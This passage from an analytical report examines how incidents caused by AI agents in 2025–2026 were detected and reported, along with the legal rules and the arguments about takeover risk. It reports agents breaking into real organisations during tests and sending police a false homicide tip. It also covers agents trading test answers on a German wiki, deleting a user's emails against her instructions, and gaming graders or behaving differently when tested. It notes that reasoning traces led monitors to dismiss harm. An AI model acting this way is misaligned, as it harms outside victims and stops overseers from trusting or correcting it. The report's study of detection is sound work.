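Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta argue that the definition of a serious incident may not cover the breach, which killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the breach, though developers might not have to report future ones. OpenAI did report it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems.

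The Act also exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the test incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but that legal experts have questioned this reading. Fischer and Presta wrote that the AI Office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. The Commission told Bloomberg in December that it had so far only requested information from the two companies, although formal proceedings could begin that month or in January.

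The White House demand plainly covered internal testing, because test incidents prompted it. Besides the false tip, Anthropic had disclosed that a model filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website after a practice version failed to load. The following week, three federal agencies published practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. Hoefer explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if no one outside the developer is affected. They also cover near misses. In December 2026, the American measures that clearly covered internal testing were the White House demand, which stated no penalty, and the agencies' practices, which were voluntary.

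### Cost, volume and self-reporting

Companies have to pay to store logs and write reports, and governments have to pay officials to read them. Full logs contain users' private requests, and the experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. New York's revenue threshold exempts small companies, so its reporting rules don't cover what those companies' models do.

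A broad duty could also produce more reports than anyone can use. *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026. Reviewing 20,000 reports at two hours each would occupy more than 20 full-time staff for a year. Sidhu and colleagues warn of similar fatigue among company staff, who must check a growing number of automated alerts. But a narrow duty misses harms that look trivial individually and are serious only in aggregate. Near misses, too, are useful mainly in large numbers, because they show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. Requiring short standard reports for minor incidents and full investigations for only a few would reduce the burden, if officials could tell early which incidents deserved attention.

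The hardest objection to answer is that companies report on themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intended, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A company that writes its own criteria can leave out the incidents that embarrass it most. Companies can also be slow to tell those affected. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

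Reporting can be expensive for an honest company. Hoefer points out that a candid report may tell a plaintiff or prosecutor exactly what the company knew and when. Let *D* be the damages and fines that follow once an incident is known, *r* the chance that it comes out even if the company hides it, and *F* the extra penalty for hiding it. Leaving reputation aside, the company does better to report only if

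*r* × (*D* + *F*) > *D*, or *F* > *D* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

If an incident would cost a company $10 million and has a 25% chance of coming out, a penalty must exceed $30 million to deter the company from hiding it. At the same chance, California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation is enough only for incidents that would cost less than about $330,000. The EU's maximum is 3% of yearly sales, or $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion, which would be enough for incidents costing up to $100 million.

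Governments can also lower *D*. In mid-November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on a software vendor's news page. Such protection reduces the legal risk of reporting honestly, but if it also covered victims' lawsuits it would weaken the deterrent that reporting is meant to strengthen. California instead exempts incident reports from its public records law, though state agencies can share the reports with one another and with the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Victims and reporters therefore cannot use that law to obtain them.

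### Whistleblowers

Employees can make hiding an incident riskier. In the example, if letting staff speak freely raised the chance of exposure from 25% to 50%, the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile would fall from $30 million to $10 million. Employees may also know about near misses that left no victim.

California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to act. New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection and independent audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

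Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. But outside investigators depend on what employees feel free to tell them. SB 53 protects employees who report to certain recipients, and private organisations that evaluate AI models are not on the list.

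## The case that highly capable agents must be made safe in advance

Some researchers think that for the most capable agents, even complete records and honest reports would come too late. A single failure might leave nobody able to learn from it. Agents trained to score well may learn to satisfy whatever people measure, even as those people become worse off. And AI may weaken the courts, newsrooms and markets that would have to respond. Any of these arguments could be right even if the other two were wrong, and they call for different rules.

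### Harm that nobody can undo

A court can make a company pay for a fraudulent purchase, but it cannot bring back the dead or make medical records private again once thousands of people have copied them. Wildavsky's trial and error allows for some losses of this kind because the rest of society survives to learn from them, but it cannot work if a failure takes away people's power to correct anything.

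Paul Christiano described such a failure in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. He heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. In a podcast interview days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. These are one expert's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against.

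In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse such a change. Once AI systems do nearly all the world's work, people who want to go back have nobody else to do that work, and the systems are powerful enough to stop them.

A simple calculation shows why good records would not be enough. Suppose engineers must see *n* failures of some kind before they can prevent it, and each failure has a probability *u* of being irreversible. The chance of getting through the lesson is

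(1 − *u*)ⁿ.

If each failure has a 5% chance (*u*) of being a disaster and engineers need ten failures to learn from, the chance that none of the ten is a disaster is about 60%. Better records let engineers learn more from each failure, and if they needed only three, the chance would rise to 86%. But even if they could learn everything from one failure, that failure would still have a 5% chance of being a disaster. Engineers can reduce that risk only by lowering *u* before the failure happens.

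Defenders of ordinary institutions reply that small failures have come first. Fischer and Presta found no breakout from a test environment that had clearly reached California's threshold for a catastrophe. A long run of minor failures is evidence that *u* is low. If agents had failed 300 times, never irreversibly, statisticians could say with 95% confidence that *u* was below about 1%.

That inference assumes that the next failures will resemble the last 300, but more capable agents may fail differently. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" within a few months. People might then learn little from failures before the jump about failures after it, and they would have only months to apply what they had learned. Small failures are most reassuring when abilities grow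 slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on slow growth.

### Agents that score well

Christiano's older argument, in *What failure looks like* (2019), concerns failures that people don't recognise as failures. Machine learning tries many variations of a system and keeps those that do better on some measure, so it is much better at achieving goals that people can measure than goals they can't. For example, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. While a system is weak, the easiest way to improve the measure is often to achieve the underlying goal. A more capable system can find other ways, and Christiano expected the measure and the goal to diverge slowly, with no single disaster to alert anyone.

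Complaints, ratings and sales are measures too. Suppose the debt-collection firm rewards its agent for money recovered and penalises it for complaints. The agent could learn to reduce complaints by treating debtors fairly, or by pressing hardest on people who never complain. When developers use a feedback channel as a training target, it becomes less reliable as evidence.

The essay's second half describes a more sudden failure. Training can favour systems that seek influence, because influence helps them do well on many tasks. Such systems might behave well while good behaviour kept them in use, then fail together during some other crisis.

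Two years later, Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) explored whether a competent society could escape the problem, imagining people who handle AI better than he expected. AI systems run more and more of the economy, and occasionally one does something that looks good at first but turns out badly. People take each case seriously and add better sensors, stricter audits and other AI systems as checks. Each improvement works for a while, but the agents also learn to satisfy the new checks, and AI does a growing share of the work that people would need to understand. Eventually nobody can distinguish a good outcome from one that only appears good. Christiano did not offer this as a forecast, and placed it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of its main assumptions, which included an alignment problem harder than he expected.

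People may stop understanding the work AI agents do at all. Christiano pointed out in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that a person who deploys an AI system today usually has to know the field it will work in, but that AI may take over deployment too.

By November 2026, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the lectures, were saying that the problem already existed. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that both men called this technique a temporary fix, because it rewards high scores rather than real help, and AI systems are learning to game the grading. According to Gibbs, Christiano also said that AI systems can realise when they are being tested and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

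Critics can answer that people often catch today's agents misbehaving. Some people who worry about future models agree that today's mostly behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) told colleagues at Anthropic that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about later ones. Patel writes that Christiano himself thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But counting the agents people have caught cannot show how many they missed.

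Reporters and courts also have an advantage over a fixed test, because a developer can train an agent to pass a known test but cannot easily prepare it for a question that a lawyer will think of two years later. This advantage lasts only while there is evidence that the agent did not produce, such as a bank's records or a witness's memory.

### Hidden harm and unseen harm

Much of the disagreement is about whether agents hide harm or whether nobody has looked for it. If nobody has looked, a log may already contain an accurate record of the harm, and keeping logs longer and having more people read them would help. If agents hide harm, they behave differently when they expect a check, or give a misleading account afterwards, so more records of the same kind might only provide false reassurance.

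Auditors could separate the two by giving an agent 5,000 ordinary tasks with clear signs of monitoring and 5,000 similar tasks without them, then examining all the results. If the agent did harm in about 100 tasks in each group, it would be behaving the same way whether or not it expected anyone to look. If it did harm in 10 monitored tasks and 100 unmonitored ones, it would be adapting to the monitoring, and ordinary supervision would greatly undercount the harm it does.

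After developers retrain an agent to correct the failures they have found, auditors can also test it with a measure that played no part in the training. A real improvement should appear on both this measure and the one the developers used. If the agent improves only on the developers' measure, it has learned only to satisfy that measure.

Auditors can also compare an agent's account of its work with an independent record. Careless errors should sometimes make the agent look worse than it was, while errors meant to hide something would nearly all make it look better. Even so, a flattering error doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive. Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* that the part of an AI system that talks to users may be sincere and yet not control what the system does. He compares it to Germany's ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who seems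 to have believed his own reassurances until hours before Germany invaded. An agent's apology or denial is therefore weak evidence for or against an intent to deceive.

Investigators could estimate how much harm goes unseen with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose complaints reveal 40 harmful acts, an audit reveals 50, and 20 appear on both lists. If the two methods find cases independently, the total is about 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100. The two lists contain 70 different acts, so about 30 remain unseen. But if an agent hides the same acts from both victims and auditors, neither list will include them and the estimate will be too low. Investigators would therefore need the monitoring experiment as well.

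Clean results would apply only to the agent that auditors tested. A more capable one might recognise an unannounced audit too.

### Institutions that depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they depend on people. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and firms need them as workers and customers. If AI does this work more cheaply, those in charge have less reason to care what people want, even if no agent deceives anyone.

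Their closest historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. These governments need little tax from their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

Market exit would also lose force. Household spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so a boycott by households that account for a tenth of that spending would withdraw 7% of total demand. If AI-run firms came to trade mostly with one another, and household spending fell to 20% of the economy, the same boycott would withdraw only 2%. Strikes by workers, who now receive about 60% of national income, would matter less to employers who could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to draft and interpret more of the law,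 which could make it so complex that people could not use it without AI. Injured people might then have little idea how to exercise their right to sue.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution would rescue another, because a remedy in one can make people more dependent on another. For example, if the state took over AI profits and shared them out, people would rely on the state for their income, while the state would no longer rely on them for taxes.

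The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he says that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people's expectations of advanced AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion against it. Even if people resisted, as Jedlička shows they probably would, they might not succeed. They would also have to recognise the problem early, while employers and governments still needed them.

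### A version without superhuman AI

Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that ordinary AI is enough to do the damage. They say it erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people from one another. They ask readers to imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 because its AI system found an unpaid bill that no official can explain. The taxpayer may know the demand is wrong but has no reasoning to contest.

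The same changes could weaken detection from inside an organisation. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting a supposed American missile launch that turned out to be a computer error. Whistleblowers take similar risks with their jobs. If AI replaces the clerks, analysts and junior editors who might have objected, fewer people can notice a harm and tell a reporter. Newsrooms must also compete for attention with large amounts of cheap AI-written text.

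Hartzog and Silbey rely on theory and examples more than on comparisons between institutions that adopted AI and similar ones that did not, so it is hard to tell how much of the institutional decline AI caused. A review of their article on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, notes that polls have shown public trust in institutions falling year after year, and Hartzog and Silbey cite research that dates the decline of American civic life to the 1960s. Their claim that AI rarely produces original ideas is out of date, but most of their argument does not depend on it.

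AI can also strengthen the channels. A rejected job applicant can use a chatbot to learn which grounds for rejection are unlawful and to help write the complaint. With AI, a reporter can search thousands of court documents in an afternoon, and a regulator can group complaints that describe the same fault in different words. If easier forms and free drafting help made victims who can name a culprit five times as likely to complain, agencies could expect five times as many reports. But easier complaining would not help victims who never notice the harm.

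When complaints take little effort to file, false ones can make real harm harder to find. Hartzog and Silbey quote a rule of thumb that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much effort as producing it. An agency that receives twice as many real complaints and a hundred times as many false ones may find less harm than before, unless its own software can sort them. Kolt warns that AI monitors may share the weaknesses of the agents they check, and that warning applies to this software too.

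### Whether rules can anticipate the right danger

People who would regulate in advance have to decide what to prevent, and experts' views of the danger have changed quickly. Christiano began his 2019 essay by doubting that catastrophe would come from a powerful, malicious AI that surprised its creators and quickly gained the upper hand. By 2026 he was warning of an AI takeover within three years. Rules designed to prevent a slow decline could easily have failed to prevent a fast takeover.

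Another essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as a social technology, comparable to markets and bureaucracies. It argues that AI's consequences are impossible to predict but that researchers can study them as they happen. That approach suits harms that unfold over years, but it offers little protection against a failure that would make further study impossible.

If agents can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, a good test result before release may be as misleading as a low number of complaints afterwards. Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligent AI under control. A law requiring proof that such systems are safe would therefore effectively ban them for now.

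Gibbs reports that Christiano wants developers to stop training larger and smarter models until they have the means to slow down safely later. His proposal does not depend on predicting the exact danger. Stopping would delay whatever good those models would have done, and he accepts that if one country stopped, a rival might carry on.

A pause or a safety test would do less about gradual disempowerment. Existing models could keep replacing workers and officials during a pause. Each model could also pass its test, because in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, every agent may be doing exactly what its operator asked. They recommend measures aimed at institutions, such as human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get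 around a limit the more money it costs them.

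## Who noticed the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

Developers found most of the known break-ins by AI agents in their own logs, sometimes months after they happened. Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken into its systems, but at least two other organisations did not notice their own break-ins. People noticed at once when an agent deleted their files or attacked them by name in public.

The table covers 13 of the best-documented incidents, in order of when they began. The two with no known starting date come last.

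| Incident | Began | Who noticed first | Source known | Public learned | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deletes a customer's database | July 2025 | The customer | At once | Within days | Ordinary use |
| Claude breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | Anthropic, from its logs | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Testing |
| An agent deletes a Meta director's emails | February 2026 | The user | At once | Same month | Ordinary use |
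| An agent publishes an attack on a matplotlib maintainer | February 2026 | The maintainer | Operator unknown at first | Within days | Ordinary use |
| Meta's in-house agent gives advice that exposes data | March 2026 | People inside Meta | Within about a week | About a week later | Ordinary use |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, from its logs | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Testing |
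| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | Break-in 16 July, source 21 July | Testing |
| Claude sends police a false homicide tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, from its logs | 28 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Testing |
| Agents at the UK AI Security Institute target real organisations | 25 July 2026 | The institute's security team | 28 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | Testing |
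| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breaks into a company | Unclear | Unclear | By early August 2026 | 5 or 6 August 2026 | Testing |
| OpenAI's agents use a German wiki as a message board | Unclear | Probably OpenAI | By August 2026 | Early September 2026 | Testing |

The person or company affected was the first to notice four of the 13 incidents. A developer or tester found six through its own logs or monitoring. Reporters broke the news of the other three, with help from insiders, internal documents or outside researchers. None first came to light through a lawsuit or a customer's departure.

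### Hugging Face and OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted them to unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. They traced it to a security test but saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the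 public about the incident on 21 July.

Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the intrusion, and it came from comparing two companies' records. Hugging Face might have identified the operator alone, since it had the server name. But it is a technology company with a security team, and few outside victims could have done the same. They would need a standard way to trace an agent to its operator, which proposed tracing protocols are meant to provide.

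OpenAI had also received three warnings before the break-in:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that agents had set up, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff linked it to a security test, but the team on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
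- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Through OpenAI's monitoring, somebody saw something wrong on each of these occasions. But in early July the leaders of incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

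The warnings support the case for reporting near misses, but only if the reports are quick. If OpenAI had been required to tell the authorities what it found on 5 July, California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, leaving an official three days before the intrusion began to read the report and persuade OpenAI to stop.

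### Searches prompted by another company's disclosure

Anthropic checked its own logs because of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July its staff began searching the transcripts of 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

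Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by then, and neither had detected anything. In the most serious incident, Claude got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, so a third party detected part of the harm, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own search.

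In all four runs of one incident, Claude wrote in its logged reasoning that the system it was attacking was real, and kept attacking it. Nobody had read the transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some risky tests as they ran, but it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its security work had overlooked tests in general, especially those run in outside firms' environments.

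Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those runs, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

The dedicated search in July missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, when it was collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and noticed a batch that the search had left out. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September, about eight months after the break-in. Anthropic might not have found the break-in if it had not been preparing for an outside review.

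By then Anthropic had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Less serious incidents were still coming to light weeks later. Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude had sent it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Claude was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description"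 in the area, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

The tip went to spam and never reached detectives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police learned of it only on 7 October, when Anthropic told them and they found it in the website's records. They had held the tip for 81 days but had no reason to look for it, and they could not have known from the wording that an AI model wrote it. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

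### How the UK and Meta cases came out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught its own incident much sooner. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. The activity took place from 25 to 28 July, and the attempts failed and did no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

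Detection took AISI three days, and took Anthropic about three months for the earliest of its incidents from April. AISI's team noticed data leaving the network, while Anthropic later found its incidents in transcripts. The comparison is not quite fair, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and so had more reason to monitor the connection, whereas Anthropic believed its tests had no internet access.

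Meta's case became public through the press. Reuters, citing sources who spoke to the technology news site The Information, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an unidentified company and altered its internal systems. Fortune (2026) reported that The Information broke the story on 6 August and that Meta then confirmed it, but a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August.

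The testing firm Irregular had supplied the test environments in both Meta's case and Anthropic's, and it told Reuters that the same fault had caused both. A shared supplier can spread one mistake to several developers, as this one did, but once one developer discovers the mistake, the others know where to look.

### Outsiders who went looking

Outside researchers uncovered one case by searching the open web. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used the wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

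*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the activity for weeks. OpenAI therefore probably knew about it before the researchers did. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that incident. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents.

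After Reuters published the story, other volunteers joined the search. A follow-up Reuters story carried by Euronext reported that Von Arx's group had counted credible finds on 23 more sites. "We have no idea how much is out there," she said. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts six of the affected wikis, said that OpenAI had not contacted him.

This is the clearest case of journalism working as a feedback channel. As with the Chicago broadcast about strip searches, other people learned what to look for from one published example. But the researchers could find the edits only because the agents had left them on public pages. They could not have found the false homicide tip or the break-ins at private companies this way.

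### Harm that people saw at once

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer knew what he had lost and which agent had deleted it, and he described the episode on social media within days. In February 2026, an agent published an article online attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, after he rejected its code. He also noticed quickly and could see that an agent had written the article, but he couldn't see who was running it, so attribution was harder for him than for Replit's customer.

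Also in February, an agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She had told it to suggest deletions but do nothing without her approval, according to ComplexDiscovery.

All three people used or looked after what the agent damaged, or found their own name in what it wrote. They were a software entrepreneur, a Meta director and the maintainer of a popular program, so they could expect people to read what they posted. An office worker who loses 200 emails to an agent will notice just as quickly, but perhaps only the IT department will hear about it.

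Ordinary use can also produce harm that its victims cannot see. In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. According to Futurism, the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee acted on the answer, which was partly wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the access. The users whose data was exposed had no way to notice, and the public found out because reporters learned of internal communications and an incident report.

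### Testing and ordinary use

Nine of the 13 incidents arose in testing and four in ordinary use. These counts don't show that agents cause most of their harm in tests, because developers often switch off safeguards during security tests to measure what a model can do, which makes incidents more likely. Anthropic reported that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main break-ins, and that a different set used in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

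Companies have also searched their test logs much more thoroughly than anyone has searched the logs of ordinary use. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts came largely from its own tests and training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) notes that the behaviour Anthropic disclosed in October occurred in internal use as well as in tests, but the internal users were Anthropic's own staff. Nobody has published a comparable search of what customers' agents did.

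Such a search might come too late anyway. Anthropic found the January break-in about seven months after it happened, and the usual limit on keeping customers' data is 30 days.

Detection in these cases depended more on who was looking than on how serious the harm was. A false tip that did almost no damage came to light because Anthropic was checking that kind of transcript. A more harmful message from a customer's agent, such as the debt collector's email to the wrong man's employer, might leave no record that anyone would check.

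### Whether the agents hid what they did

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence of its actions in the four break-ins. The harm had gone unnoticed because nobody had read the relevant transcripts, and a dedicated search found three of the four incidents within a day. This supports the case for longer and fuller records more than the argument that agents will defeat any check.

However, Anthropic tried out new automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness, and they would have missed the PyPI incident. Claude had written repeatedly that it was inside a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. A log can therefore record a harmful act completely and also contain an explanation that leads a reviewer to dismiss it.

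People can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of an exercise. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning parts of the PyPI transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. Claude's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, and Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic had not released any transcripts when it published the July account, so readers had only the company's interpretation.

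### What incident databases miss

Researchers who want to count AI failures usually use public databases. In the AI Incident Database, editors group press reports under numbered incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories and summarises them automatically. Both depend on somebody publishing a story first.

An incident database entry can depend on a single press report. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists only one article, from The Verge, for the data exposure at Meta. If the reporter had not learned of Meta's internal documents, the entry would probably not exist.

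Databases also record incidents late. Someone who consulted one at the end of June 2026 could have found the Replit deletion, Yue's emails, the attack on the maintainer and the data exposure at Meta, but none of the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude, although at least two had already happened. A count by publication date would show break-ins rise suddenly from July onwards, partly because companies had started searching for them.

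Automatic summaries add errors. The OECD monitor has at least three entries on the German wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the activity to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says it started in May 2023. At least one date must be wrong, and probably both are, since OpenAI released its first web-browsing agent in 2025. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the wiki with the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI describes as unrelated. Anyone counting entries would include the wiki at least three times and might not include Hugging Face separately.

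These faults matter because researchers build on the databases. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, of which 1,143 (86%) came from the OECD monitor, after removing duplicates. They warn that such collections reflect what gets reported, lack technical detail, assign causes inconsistently and cover some countries better than others. For 112 incidents, the reports contained too little information to classify the harm to the child. Two team members separately classified a sample of 150 incidents and agreed only moderately on what had gone wrong, so the team treats its findings about causes as provisional.

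The databases include incidents with outside victims. One of the 1,331 incidents concerns a student near Baltimore whom armed police handcuffed after an AI system mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Another concerns Spanish schoolgirls whose classmates used an app to make fake nude images of them. In both cases someone could see the harm and had a reason to talk about it. The databases are weakest where the victim does not see the harm. Complaints and lawsuits are weakest there too, so the databases cannot show how much the other channels miss.

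### Estimating how many incidents nobody has reported

Published totals vary enormously. The table has 13 incidents, a lawsuit by California cites more than 80, and AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026. These figures are based on different definitions, and none includes undetected incidents.

Comparing two lists of cases, as ecologists do when they count fish, can give a rough estimate of the total. Suppose that victims of a certain kind of incident report 20 cases, a search of developers' logs finds 50, and 5 cases appear on both lists. The log search found 5 of the victims' 20 cases, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all cases, then its 50 are a quarter of the total, which must be about 200. In general,

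*N* ≈ *v* × *l* / *m* = 20 × 50 / 5 = 200,

where *v* is the number of cases that victims found, *l* the number in the logs and *m* the number on both lists. The lists contain 65 different cases between them, so about 135 remain unseen.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same agents, the same period and the same definition of an incident, and neither contains false cases.
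- Investigators can tell when two entries describe the same case.
- A case that appears on one list is no more or less likely to appear on the other.
- The cases do not differ in ways that make some of them easier for both victims and log searches to find.

Matching is difficult because a victim may know only that somebody broke in, while a log may list a server that the victim has never heard of. OpenAI and Hugging Face made a match by comparing stolen credentials. When few cases overlap, matching errors can change the estimate substantially. The estimate of 200 would rise to 333 if investigators recognised only three of the five shared cases, and fall to 125 if they wrongly matched three extra pairs.

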